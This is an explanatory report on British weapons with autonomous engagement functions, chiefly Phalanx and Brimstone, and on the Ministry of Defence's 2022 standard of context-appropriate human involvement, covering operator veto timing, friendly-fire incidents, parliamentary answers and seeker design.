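# British weapons with autonomous engagement functions and the UK standard of human involvement

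## Autonomous functions in weapons and the British rule on human involvement

The British armed forces own weapons that can carry out part or all of an attack without a fresh human order. One is a ship's gun that can open fire on an incoming missile by itself. Another is a missile that can search a stretch of ground and strike a vehicle its launching crew never saw. These abilities are called autonomous functions. *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, reports that automatic air defences had by then been in use for more than twenty years, and cites an estimate that 89 countries had them. Since June 2022 the Ministry of Defence has required people to be involved, in a way that suits the circumstances, when weapons identify, select and attack targets.

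The ministry also says that Britain has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop any. Both the rule and this assurance appear in the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement on artificial intelligence, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. On its face, the assurance is hard to reconcile with a missile that finds its own target. The ministry's answer to the House of Lords is more puzzling, because it repeats the assurance and then immediately describes what the ministry would ensure "when deploying autonomous weapon systems".

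The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, sent in 2024, defines "fully" autonomous weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. A weapon can therefore hit a target that no person selected without counting as fully autonomous, as long as people were suitably involved at some stage. The American definition that the academic Tom Watts quoted in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* instead depends on whether a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The British denial is consistent under the UK's own definition, but it gives very little information about what happens at the moment of attack. Whether a weapon is fully autonomous depends on what counts as suitable involvement, which has to be worked out for each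 weapon.

### The steps of an attack

A soldier with a rifle picks a target and fires at it in nearly one act. In a guided weapon, these are separate steps, and a designer can assign each to a person or a machine.

| Step | A person's version | A machine's version |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | An operator notices something on a screen | A radar or a missile's seeker registers an echo |
| Classify | The operator judges what it is from its speed, shape and behaviour | Software compares the echo with stored criteria |
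| Select | Someone designates one object among several | Software ranks the matches, or takes the first |
| Decide to fire | Someone gives the order for that object | The system fires once the criteria are met |
| Guide | Someone holds a laser spot on the object | The seeker steers the missile |
| Abort | Someone orders a ceasefire or diverts the missile | The weapon breaks off when the match fails |

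When applied to a machine, "select" and "decide" mean only that software applies a rule to sensor readings and the weapon acts on the result. This does not require artificial intelligence. A radar that accepts anything low, fast and inbound is performing a crude form of classification. The ministry's research arm would call that automated rather than autonomous. According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, the research arm defines an automated system as one that performs set tasks within limits fixed by people, and an autonomous system as one that uses AI to determine its own course of action and can respond to situations it was not programmed for. The 2022 rule lists the steps without specifying a technique, although it appears in a document about AI.

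Military planners usually define the sequence more broadly. British forces follow a six-phase NATO targeting cycle, which the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology outlined in a 2026 article on the "digital targeting web", a planned network that will connect British sensors to weapons. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the conflict-monitoring group Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, also has six stages, from data collection to damage assessment after a strike. These broader schemes suit the study of headquarters software that proposes targets. With guns and missiles, most of the dispute is about the point of attack, when a person or machine selects a particular object and the weapon fires at it or steers into it.

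The parts of the targeting web are called "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors", the last being whatever acts on the decision. In one hypothetical case in the 2026 article, a warship detects drones heading for a British base and destroys some of them. People at a headquarters then confirm the threat from the rest and order a jet to shoot them down. The human decision about the jet is explicit, but it is unclear who or what decided that the ship should fire. In the three-part scheme, deciding ends before the effector acts, but a missile with its own seeker may make some of the decisions in flight.

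### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human involvement refer to a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if she must approve each attack before the weapon can carry it out. She is on the loop if she supervises the weapon in real time and it attacks unless she stops it. People are out of the loop if nobody can intervene in the weapon's attacks once it has been activated.

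These labels fit a step at a given moment much better than they fit a whole weapon, because the operator's role can change while the weapon stays the same. For example, a naval gun may have a manual mode and an automatic mode, in which it may fire at any object that meets preset criteria without a separate order for each. The operator is in the loop in manual mode and on the loop in automatic mode. But if a missile is approaching at 300 metres a second and the gun automatically opens fire at three kilometres, she has ten seconds to notice that something is wrong and act, and less if several missiles arrive together. She may then be out of the loop in practice, although she is still on it according to the operating manual.

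A missile's category can depend on when its seeker locks on to a target. With lock-on before launch, the seeker is fixed on an object when the missile leaves the aircraft, so a crew member may have chosen that object. The missile may still be fire-and-forget, needing no guidance from the crew after release. With lock-on after launch, the seeker finds an object after the missile is released, perhaps anywhere within a programmed search area, and the crew has decided to fire without choosing what to hit. One missile may offer both modes, so knowing that it destroyed a truck is little evidence of whether a person chose that truck. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology says that a single system can have several modes needing different amounts of human input, and that reports of autonomous weapons in combat are disputed partly because it is unclear which mode was in use.

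The ministry prefers a five-level scale, which a House of Lords committee reproduced in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary of its inquiry into AI in weapon systems. The levels run from "human operated" through "operator assistance", "task autonomy" and "conditional autonomy" to "highly autonomous". Under conditional autonomy, an operator selects an action and the system carries it out under supervision in specified conditions, which is close to having a person on the loop. Under task autonomy, an operator starts pre-set tasks and the system carries them out independently. That description would seem to fit both a missile locked on to a chosen tank and a missile sent to look for tanks. The scale's failure to separate these two cases is a serious gap, because the difference between them is the most important one for judging human control.

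### The 2022 standard and the four weapons

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which followed a decade of shifting official language, requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The Ministry of Defence added that this could mean either that a person supervises the weapon in real time or that people control it by setting its "operational parameters". In real-time supervision, a person watches the weapon work and can stop it before it strikes. In the second form of control, people decide beforehand where, when and against what kind of object the weapon may act, and then let it act.

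So a weapon can meet the standard with nobody watching it. The ministry argued that people can keep rigorous control without always supervising in real time, and that insisting on supervision could hamper a weapon unnecessarily. Its example was a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, whose defences may have to open fire faster than a human could react. This example favours the ministry's argument because a missile closing on a warship is an unusually unambiguous target. A witness similarly told the UK Parliament inquiry that a system used purely for a ship's self-defence in an obvious battle could have almost full autonomy.

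The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) accepted that the appropriate level of autonomy depends on the setting. Fighting at sea, or with a high-speed air-defence system, might justify more autonomy than fighting in a complex urban environment. The response also described human involvement as extending over a weapon's whole life, from testing and training before use, through targeting procedures and monitoring during use, to investigations afterwards. All of this is sensible, but it makes the standard harder to fail, because a ministry that can count a test programme as human involvement will always have some to show.

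The rule was still in force in April 2026. In a written answer that month, *Armed Forces* (2026), the defence minister Luke Pollard ruled out developing or using autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement. In *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), the Ministry of Defence promises a new policy framework on the responsible use of AI.

Four British systems raise different questions about the standard. Phalanx is a radar-directed, rapid-firing gun that protects a ship at close range, and the parliamentary science office's 2022 briefing gives it as the British example of automatic air defence. Brimstone is a guided missile that aircraft fire at vehicles. According to the same briefing, users can programme the dual-mode version in advance to search a specific area and use its sensors to identify, track and strike vehicles there.

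The ministry and the manufacturer BAE Systems developed the combat drone Taranis to demonstrate technology and never meant it to enter service. The Register (2018), a technology news site, relayed campaigners' concern that the drone could reportedly take off, fly to an operational area and plot its own route there while "searching for targets". Sea Viper, the air-defence missile system of the Royal Navy's Type 45 destroyers, reaches much farther than Phalanx. The destroyers are the navy's main contribution to British air and missile defence, and the investment plan would give them their first capability against ballistic missiles by 2028.

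### Five questions for each weapon

Five plainer questions are better for comparing a gun with a missile and a drone than the loop labels or the official scale, which are both too coarse.

1. Who or what chooses the particular object? Someone who puts a laser spot on a tank has chosen that tank. Someone who sends a missile to attack tanks in a valley has chosen a category, and software settles which tank.
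2. When does the last human decision fall? It may come a second before firing, or hours before, if a captain authorises automatic mode for the night. The longer the gap, the more the scene can change.
3. What limits of area, time and target type apply? Where nobody supervises, these limits are most of the human control there is, and loose ones do not amount to much.
4. Can anybody stop the attack? A ceasefire prevents the next shot. It does nothing about a missile already in the air, unless that missile accepts commands in flight.
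5. What mistake could the machine make that a person might have caught? A seeker may take a lorry for an armoured vehicle, or a friendly aircraft may match a ship's criteria for a threat. "Might" is the important word, since a tired operator with ten seconds and a radar plot may do worse than the software. The United Kingdom told the UN that autonomous systems can improve the evidence and timeliness behind decisions, and so protect civilians better.

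A good answer to one question can make up for a poor answer to another. Letting a missile attack whichever vehicle it finds first is a small concession if reconnaissance has just shown that everything in the search area belongs to an enemy tank column, but a very large one if refugees are using the road.

### Legal terms

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, applies to the use of any weapon. Its principle of distinction requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian property, and to direct attacks only at the former. Under the rules on precautions in attack, those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and must call off the attack if the target proves not to be military.

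People owe these duties, and the British government agrees that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. But the duties are easiest to perform when somebody can see the object. If the last human decision comes before anyone knows which object the weapon will strike, the crew has to do all its checking in advance, by using what it knows of the area and choosing the missile's settings accordingly. Once the missile can no longer be recalled, the crew can do little to fulfil its duty to call off the attack. How much advance checking is enough depends heavily on the place.

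An Article 36 review comes much earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Ministry of Defence presents these reviews as assurance that British weapons are lawful. But a review cannot establish that a particular attack is lawful. A missile approved for use against armoured vehicles in open country could still be unlawful to use in a crowded town.

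Rules of engagement are orders that set when and against whom forces may use their weapons. They can be stricter than the law, and they can forbid the use of some of a weapon's modes. For example, a missile able to find its own targets may never do so because its crews have orders to identify each one. The Register described rules of engagement as the "laws" that reserve firing decisions to humans, and reported a fear that they "could change". They are easier to change than laws because a government can rewrite them without going to Parliament.

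### Public and secret evidence

Policy statements, ministers' answers, evidence to Parliament and general descriptions of what the weapons can do are public, though many of the descriptions come from manufacturers, who have a commercial interest. Much less is public about the details that would answer the five questions most directly: the criteria in a ship's automatic mode, the search areas that crews have actually programmed, and the rules of engagement for a given operation. Outsiders can often establish that a mode exists but can only infer how often it is used.

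Ministers defend the secrecy on security grounds. In UK Parliament's *Uncrewed Systems*, a January 2026 written answer about uncrewed weapons, the Ministry of Defence withheld details because disclosure would prejudice commercial interests and the "capability, effectiveness, or security of the Armed Forces". The security argument has some merit, since an enemy who knew the criteria for automatic fire could design a missile to evade them. But the public must take the ministry's word on whether human involvement was appropriate in a given case. Parliament gets somewhat more information, as the ministry gave the Lords committee closed briefings during its inquiry and has undertaken to share suitable information on classified programmes with Parliament through "appropriate mechanisms".

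## Phalanx: a ship's gun that can open fire by itself, 1982 to the present

Phalanx is the oldest of the four weapons. It is also the easiest for an outsider to describe, because the US Navy, its first user, has published far more about it than the Ministry of Defence has. A single mount holds a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, two radar antennas under a tall dome, and a computer that connects them. According to the naval-history website Naval Gazing, American sailors call it R2-D2 and British sailors call it the Dalek.

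### An emergency purchase

Britain bought Phalanx in the spring of 1982, while Argentine aircraft were attacking its fleet off the Falkland Islands. Some carried the Exocet, a missile that skims the sea and gives a ship very little warning. In a memorandum printed in the US Department of State's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume XIII*, the Pentagon official Fred Iklé attributed British losses to a lack of long-range defences and adequate close-range defences. By then the losses included two destroyers, several frigates and the transport ship Atlantic Conveyor.

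The US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told his British counterpart, John Nott, on 6 May that he supported the first sale, and on 14 May the Americans supplied a two-gun system for the carrier HMS Illustrious at $9.3 million. *Falklands*, Omand's declassified record of a conversation between Nott and the navy's leaders, notes the decision to bring the ship forward and buy the gun. Britain then asked for six more. By November, according to Hansard (1982), Illustrious had its guns and HMS Invincible was due to get its own shortly. In a December answer, also in Hansard, the defence minister Geoffrey Pattie put the cost for Invincible at about £7 million.

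William Freer of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, argues that the loss of Atlantic Conveyor persuaded the navy to put close-in weapons on many more ships. Two Exocets hit her on 25 May and killed 12 men. So Britain adopted this gun in response to ships being sunk, forty years before the ministry wrote its rule on human involvement. Britain now has up to 41 systems, which rotate between active ships and ships in refit, according to Freer's paper as summarised by Allison (2026) in *Britain urged to stockpile Phalanx guns for merchant ships*. The Royal Navy's *Phalanx gun system receives 18m revamp* (2023) lists them on all four capital ships, all the Type 45 destroyers and a number of supply and landing vessels.

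### From search to kill assessment

Phalanx can carry out every step of an engagement without help from the ship's other systems. The ranges below are Naval Gazing's figures for the original model.

1. **Search.** One antenna sweeps the area around the ship and usually detects a missile at about 6,000 yards, or 5.5 km.
2. **Evaluation.** Software tests whether the object is behaving like a threat, chiefly by its speed and heading. The exact thresholds are secret. A fault in the early radar confirms that closing speed matters: helicopter blades could confuse it, so that a helicopter seemed to be approaching much faster than it was. Heading and distance matter too. In 1991 the Phalanx on the battleship USS Missouri tracked an Iraqi missile and held its fire, because the missile never came close enough to count as a threat.
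3. **Ranking.** The barrels can point in only one direction, so the computer must choose which threat to deal with first. Watts reports that the gun can track up to six targets at once.
4. **Tracking.** The other antenna follows the chosen object closely from about 4.2 km, and the mount swings round at up to 115 degrees a second. The whole system takes about three seconds to react to a new target.
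5. **Firing.** At about 1.8 km the original gun opens fire at 50 rounds a second. Later versions manage 75. The naval round is a dense metal dart with no explosive in it, which has to pierce the missile's warhead and set off the fuze.
6. **Correction.** The tracking antenna also follows the outgoing rounds. The computer calculates how closely they will pass the target, and then shifts the aim to bring that distance to zero. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting, and Naval Gazing cites an estimate that it makes the gun about ten times as lethal. The gun also scatters its rounds on purpose, to make up for small pointing errors, according to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001).
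7. **Kill assessment.** The radar keeps watching the target while the computer works out whether the gun has destroyed it. If so, the gun stops and turns to the next threat.

Phalanx selects targets only by how they move. It does not use "identification friend or foe", the coded radio exchange by which military aircraft prove that they are on the same side. A friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship could therefore pass the same tests as a missile. The current version, Block 1B, which Watts gives as the version on British ships, has an infrared camera that lets a person look at the object if there is time.

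### Manual and automatic mode

An operator controls the gun from a panel near the mount or another in the ship's operations room. In manual mode, the radar and computer still search for, evaluate and track objects. When the computer classes an object as a threat, the panel displays a recommendation to fire, and the gun does not fire until the operator acts on it. Even in this mode, the operator is approving or ignoring a target that the software has already chosen.

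In automatic mode the computer goes through the same steps and then fires the gun. The operator sees the engagement on the panel and can override it, which stops the gun from starting or continuing to fire. Both modes have the same display and operator, but if the operator fails to act in manual mode, the gun does not fire and the missile reaches the ship, whereas in automatic mode the gun fires anyway.

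The crew's most important decisions are therefore which mode to set and when to take the gun out of standby. Block 1B can combine operator-controlled and automatic fire. Against a small boat, the operator finds the target with the camera and fires bursts of 50 rounds, pausing to see the result. Meanwhile, the search radar keeps looking for missiles, which the gun can engage automatically. The same gun can have a person in the loop for the boat and on the loop for a missile within the same minute.

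The Royal Navy calls its Phalanx weapons "automated guns", a term the Ministry of Defence also used in its doctrine. But Watts warned the Lords that an operator's part in authorising a strike cannot be verified from open sources.

### What a veto is worth

A missile travelling at 300 metres a second crosses the last 1.5 km in 5 seconds and 5 km in about 17. That speed is realistic for an older missile. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)* gives 605 knots, or 311 metres a second, for an Iraqi Silkworm fired at Missouri in 1991. Some modern missiles fly about three times as fast. At these two speeds, a missile covers the ranges above in the following times.

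| Stage | Distance from ship | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Time to impact at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the missile | 5.5 km | 18 s | 6 s |
| Close tracking begins | 4.2 km | 14 s | 5 s |
| Gun opens fire | 1.8 km | 6 s | 2 s |
| Nearest useful range | 300 m | 1 s | 0.3 s |

With the slower missile, about 12 seconds pass between detection and the first shot. The system takes about three of those seconds to react, which leaves the operator at most nine to see the warning, doubt it and press the override. That is enough if she already knows that a friendly aircraft is due from that direction. If she doesn't, she has only a radar track that the software has judged hostile, perhaps a blurred infrared picture, and no time to ask anyone. With the faster missile she has about one second, which is too little time to use the override.

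Later upgrades may have shortened the interval between detection and firing. Naval Gazing reports that a faster processor roughly doubled the gun's maximum range. If the gun now opens fire at 3.7 km and still detects targets at 5.5 km, the interval falls from 12 seconds to six. Firing earlier is good for the ship but leaves less time for a human check.

A veto is even less useful after firing has begun. The rounds leave the barrel at 1,100 metres a second and, ignoring air resistance, the first of them meet the slower missile after 1.3 seconds. The operator is unlikely to save the target by stopping the gun, though she can save ammunition and perhaps limit the damage to whatever lies beyond the target.

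Manual mode ensures that a person has agreed to fire, but waiting for that agreement reduces the number of rounds that can reach the missile in time. If the gun opens fire at 1.8 km, its rounds begin to reach the missile at about 1.4 km and have just under four seconds to stop it before it comes within 300 metres. The last round that can reach it by then leaves the barrel about 4.7 seconds after the first, so at 50 rounds a second about 235 rounds can reach it. (This is roughly in line with Naval Gazing's estimate that the original magazine of 980 rounds would be enough for about five targets.) If the operator takes three seconds to respond to the recommendation, the figure falls to about 85. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, describes such guns as built for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times", which fits these figures.

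The attack on the American frigate USS Stark showed the danger of being too cautious with Phalanx. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocets at her in the Persian Gulf. The US Naval Institute's *Stark Report* says the crew put Phalanx in standby at 21:08, as the pilot was firing his second missile. A lookout reported an inbound missile a minute later. The gun never fired, and 37 sailors died. Naval Gazing says the gun was in standby because of the risk that it might attack something it should not. That risk was real, but once the crew knew they needed the gun, they had no time to change the setting.

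The decisive human choice is therefore to select automatic mode, minutes or hours before the gun fires, with some knowledge of what else is flying nearby. In the terms of the 2022 standard, this is control by setting parameters in advance, with limited real-time supervision. That supervision may catch an obvious mistake against a slow target, but it would be unwise to rely on it for more, particularly since research on air-defence crews suggests that people who only supervise a system lose track of what it is doing.

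### Basra: the same gun on land

In 2004 the US Army asked for a way to protect its bases in Iraq from rockets and mortars, and the manufacturer, Raytheon, put Phalanx on a trailer to create C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar). StrategyPage's *Air Defense* reported in May 2007 that Britain was buying C-RAM for its air base in southern Iraq. The Imperial War Museums' helmet-camera film *PHALANX GUN, 4 JUNE 2007 (TAPE 1)* (2007) shows the gun's barrel swinging round and test-firing there. Forces News' *Frightening Footage From Phalanx Battery Emerges* includes footage of 16 Regiment Royal Artillery's guns firing at incoming mortar rounds at Basra.

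Engineers changed the software so that the radar could detect objects as small as an 82 mm mortar bomb. They also connected the gun to separate radars that detect a round in flight and work out where it came from. In the sequence given in NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, the network detects a round, turns on strobe lights to send people to cover, and authorises the gun to open fire. Operators still have a role, as Lawrence (2009) showed in *C-RAM Soldiers scan Basra skies for hostile rockets*, which described an American operator at Basra whose alarm went off after six months of silent shifts. Within seconds he had acquired and tracked the rockets, sounded the general alarm and told his colleagues. The article does not make clear whether he also gave the order to fire, and the public evidence on British crews is no clearer.

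The legal requirement to distinguish military from civilian targets is simple to meet with a mortar bomb, and easier than with any target at sea. A mortar bomb has nobody on board, and no civilian object looks much like it in flight. The remaining risk is misidentifying friendly aircraft, which is serious at an air base.

At sea, darts that miss fall in the water, but over Basra they could have fallen on houses. The land version therefore fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves when their tracer burns out. This reduces the danger, but fragments still fall and some rounds in any large batch fail to self-destruct, so a gun can engage the right target and still kill someone in the street below. An operator with a few seconds cannot weigh that risk against the lives of the people in the base. Commanders have to weigh it beforehand, when they choose the ammunition, site the gun and decide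 in which directions it may fire.

The ministry's 2024 response to the Lords suggested that high-speed air defence might justify more autonomy and a complex urban setting might justify less. A C-RAM gun near a city falls into both categories, and the ministry's guidance gives no way of deciding between them. Watts pointed out that the United States had explained to a UN meeting how people and machine share the work in C-RAM, and suggested the presentation as a model for Britain.

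In March 2026, the defence minister Luke Pollard was asked about buying the land version of Phalanx to counter rockets, artillery, mortars and drones. He said only that the government would prioritise air-defence investments against the threat (Ministry of Defence, *Defence Equipment*, 2026).

### Two failures in allied service

On 25 February 1991 the American frigate USS Jarrett was helping to protect the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that produces a false radar echo to draw missiles away from a ship. Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit Missouri, two to three miles away, and one went through a guest berth. GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, a Pentagon account, records no casualties, but Naval Gazing mentions one man slightly injured.

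The accounts also differ about the circumstances. GulfLINK places the burst during the engagement in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down a Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, during a false alarm. In that version, Iraqi troops had dynamited an oil well, the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw the smoke and warned of a probable missile, and Missouri launched chaff. The false alarm seems more likely, because the most detailed account, by the naval historian Paul Stilwell, also treats the two events as separate.

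According to the Pentagon, the gun "malfunctioned" for "some reason". Chaff drifts with the wind, so a working speed test should have rejected it. The gun made the error of firing at the chaff, but people contributed by sounding a false alarm and leaving the gun in automatic mode with a friendly ship beyond the chaff. Nobody overrode the gun before it fired, and the burst was too short for anyone to do much during it.

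The Japanese destroyer Yugiri had a worse accident on 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii. An American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx. The radar locked on to the aircraft instead, and the operator gave the order to fire before the aircraft had flown clear of the gun. The aircraft caught fire and crashed, but both crew members ejected and survived. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the accident was blamed first on a mechanical fault and then on human error.

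How serious the human error was depends on the length of the tow cable, which the two governments disagreed about. American officials said the target was 2.5 miles behind the aircraft. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, the target would have followed more than 20 seconds later, so the operator would only have had to wait. A Japanese official said the cable was 100 metres long, which would have made the gap about half a second and the exercise itself reckless.

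On either figure, Yugiri's gun had a person in the loop. The radar picked out the wrong object and the operator accepted it, even though the weather was good and everyone knew that a friendly aircraft was towing the target. The engagement would have satisfied a rule that a human must order every shot. This suggests that a human order adds little protection unless the person can independently check what the machine has selected. The incident does not show that automatic mode is safer, since the gun would probably have fired at the A-6 in that mode too.

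### The answers of March 2026

In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked which directive authorised the use of Phalanx "in a fully automated capacity". The junior minister Al Carns replied on 18 March, in the Ministry of Defence's *Navy* (2026), that strict rules of engagement govern Phalanx, as they do all lethal equipment, and that the ministry does not disclose internal directives on the use of weapons because they are operationally sensitive. He neither confirmed nor denied that crews use the gun in this way.

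Pollard was then asked whether the gun was permitted to defeat crewed aeroplanes or helicopters. He replied on 31 March, in a second Ministry of Defence answer titled *Navy* (2026), that the gun's primary purpose was to counter incoming missiles and other immediate threats from the air or the surface. The ministry would consider any use against crewed aircraft "on a case-by-case basis", in line with international law and operational necessity. He said the detailed rules were classified, partly to preserve "operational ambiguity".

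Case-by-case consideration is plausible in manual mode but much harder to reconcile with automatic mode, in which, according to the US Navy, Phalanx detects, evaluates and engages both anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft. Nobody considers an individual aircraft if the gun fires at whatever meets its criteria. Pollard's assurance can still be true if crews select automatic mode only when they are confident that no crewed aircraft will come near, or if they have orders to override the gun whenever one does. Either rule would be sensible, and the times in the table above are a reason to prefer the first, but the public has no means of knowing whether either exists.

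The first question was only about the name of a directive, and the security reasons for keeping the gun's firing criteria secret do not obviously apply to that name.

### Combat use and retirement

Despite its many years at sea, Phalanx has hardly ever fired at a hostile missile from a ship. *Last line of defense*, published by the manufacturer's parent company, RTX, describes the first such engagement, in the Red Sea in early 2024, when the gun on the American destroyer USS Gravely stopped a Houthi cruise missile seconds from impact. Naval Gazing adds the only other public detail, that this happened within a mile of the ship, a distance the missile would cover in a little over five seconds at 300 metres a second. The documented British combat use is on land, at Basra. There is therefore little evidence that automatic mode works in a real attack at sea. There is also little evidence about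 how often it goes wrong, because crews seldom leave the gun free to fire when friendly aircraft are nearby.

Phalanx is likely to stay in British service for some years. The navy's other close-in gun, the Dutch Goalkeeper, reached its out-of-service date in March 2017, according to Mönch's *Alternative GOALKEEPER Now Out of UK Service*. Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's purchasing arm, announced in *714524451-Phalanx Close In Weapons System (CIWS) In-Service Support (ISS) PAC 5* (2025) that it intended to pay Babcock about £61 million before tax to support Phalanx from October 2026 to July 2031. The notice sets no retirement date. Freer wants the navy to store the guns as it replaces them, for use on merchant ships in a crisis, which would extend their working lives. The Type 45 destroyers that carry them may also serve longer than planned, and UK Defence Journal reported in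 July 2026 that ministers expect to decide in 2027–28.

### The five questions applied to Phalanx

1. **Who or what chooses the particular object?** Software does, in both modes, when the target is in the air. In manual mode a person must agree before the gun fires. Against small boats the operator makes the choice with the camera.
2. **When does the last human decision fall?** In manual mode it falls seconds before impact, when the operator orders the gun to fire. In automatic mode the last decision that anyone has to make is to switch the mode on, and the gap could be minutes or a whole watch.
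3. **What limits apply?** The gun's short reach is a strict limit on area, and at sea it usually keeps civilians out of danger. The limit on target type is weaker, because the criteria describe motion and cannot separate a missile from a fast aircraft. The limit on time is whatever the captain's orders make it, and those are secret.
4. **Can anybody stop the attack?** Yes, with the override, and a person who is already expecting a friendly aircraft may manage it. Against a supersonic missile the override is a formality.
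5. **What mistake could the machine make that a person might have caught?** It could fire at a friendly aircraft or a decoy, or hit something beyond the target. Someone who knew what was in the sky and on the water might have stopped Jarrett's gun, had the burst been longer. Yugiri's operator knew that a friendly aircraft was there and fired anyway.

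## Brimstone's original design: a missile that finds its own target, 1996 to 2005

Brimstone has to search for its target, whereas Phalanx fires at objects coming towards it. A fast jet releases the 50 kg missile towards an area where the crew expects enemy tanks. The missile searches the area with a radar in its nose and attacks a vehicle that the crew may never have seen. The Ministry of Defence ordered Brimstone in 1996, and the RAF brought it into service in March 2005. The laser guidance for which it is now best known was added in 2008.

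### A requirement for autonomy

The requirement dates from the last decade of the Cold War. The RAF expected to face massed Soviet armour in Germany, and its anti-tank weapon was the BL755 cluster bomb, which a pilot had to drop while flying low over the tanks and their air defences. According to Think Defence, a British defence website, the RAF reasoned that a war would end in NATO's defeat or in nuclear strikes before Britain could train new crews or build new aircraft, so the existing crews would have to survive several missions each. They therefore needed a weapon that they could release from a distance, in any weather, without finding each tank themselves.

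They also needed to destroy many tanks quickly. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by the weapons leader of the first squadron to receive the missile, quotes Air Chief Marshal Sir Jock Stirrup as saying that destroying a single Soviet tank would once have taken 21 Jaguar bombers. With Brimstone, one aircraft could destroy a dozen tanks.

In 1982 the ministry considered but rejected Maverick, an American missile that the crew locks on to a target before launch. According to the National Audit Office (2000), which checks government spending for Parliament, the ministry wanted a weapon at least ten times as effective as BL755 and judged Maverick to be about twice as effective. British aircraft could not carry enough Mavericks to stop massed armour, and the missile could not detect and recognise targets by itself. Britain was therefore deliberately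 seeking a weapon that could find its own targets, whereas it had bought Phalanx in a hurry to protect ships under attack.

The government withdrew the funding in the defence cuts at the end of the Cold War, then revived the project after the 1991 Gulf War, in which the RAF used less than 0.5 per cent of the BL755s it had taken to the region. Five companies bid, and GEC-Marconi, whose missile business later became part of MBDA, won with Brimstone. Hansard (1999) dates the contract to 6 November 1996.

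The project summary by the National Audit Office (2000) lists ten key requirements. The second is "Autonomous operation after launch", and the third is the detection and attack of main battle tanks, armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled guns. The others include the probability of a kill, resistance to countermeasures, reliability and cost. None of the ten specifies what the missile must avoid hitting, though the full specification, which is secret, may have done so. The omission is understandable if planners imagined a Soviet tank regiment crossing open country, but less so if they imagined one on West German roads, which refugees would probably have filled.

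By 2000 the ministry had recognised the problem. After the Kosovo war it ordered some Mavericks after all, because it considered them ideal for single targets where the risk to civilians was high and the rules of engagement were tight. It described Brimstone, which did not enter service until 2005, as a complementary weapon for use against massed armoured formations.

### How the seeker sorts vehicles

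Brimstone's radar works at 94 GHz, a wavelength of about 3.2 mm. The width of a radar beam depends on the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so short waves let a missile's small antenna produce a narrow beam. An antenna as wide as the missile's body, 18 cm, would produce a beam about one degree across, covering a patch some 18 m wide at a distance of 1 km. At 35 GHz, the frequency of the American Hellfire's radar seeker, the patch would be nearly 50 m wide. However, rain and fog weaken the shorter waves faster. Alabaster and Lewis (2005), radar specialists at Cranfield University, estimated in *The Who, What, Where and When of Radar Targeting* that the seeker could detect a tank at about 2 km.

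Mulholland calls the seeker a "push-broom". It scans a strip of ground ahead of the missile and to each side, and the missile's forward flight carries the strip across the search area. The missile cruises about 300 m above the ground and faster than sound, so it covers 2 km in less than six seconds. In that time the software must detect an object, accept or reject it as a target, and steer the missile into it if accepted.

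A patch 18 m wide is too coarse to show the outline of a tank, so much of the detail has to come from measuring distance. According to Mulholland, the seeker transmits a continuous wave whose frequency keeps changing. The frequency of an echo shows when that part of the wave left the antenna, and therefore how far it has travelled. Alabaster and Lewis instead describe a pulsed radar, which would time its echoes. A wider band of frequencies gives a finer measurement. Alabaster and Lewis give the general example of a radar with a 500 MHz band, which can separate points 30 cm apart. That would divide a vehicle 7 m long into about 23 slices, and the strength of each slice's echo would form a profile of the vehicle.

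The missile's computer compares what the radar measures with signatures stored in its memory. Brimstone's own algorithm is secret, but Alabaster and Lewis describe a common method called template matching. For each stored template, the software takes the difference between the measured and stored values at every point, squares the differences and averages them:

error = (1/N) × Σ (measured value − stored value)²

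Here N is the number of points. The template with the smallest error is the best match. If its error is above a set limit, the software can dismiss the object as clutter (unwanted echoes from trees, buildings and the like). A strict limit reduces the number of lorries accepted as tanks, but it also makes the missile fly past tanks that are partly hidden.

In research that Alabaster and Lewis reviewed, recognition got worse once a tank's turret had turned 10 degrees from its position in the stored template. The researchers proposed a template for every 20 degrees of turret rotation, which means 18 turret positions for one type of tank, without allowing for open hatches or tools strapped to the hull. Alabaster and Lewis thought this was probably still too few at such short wavelengths.

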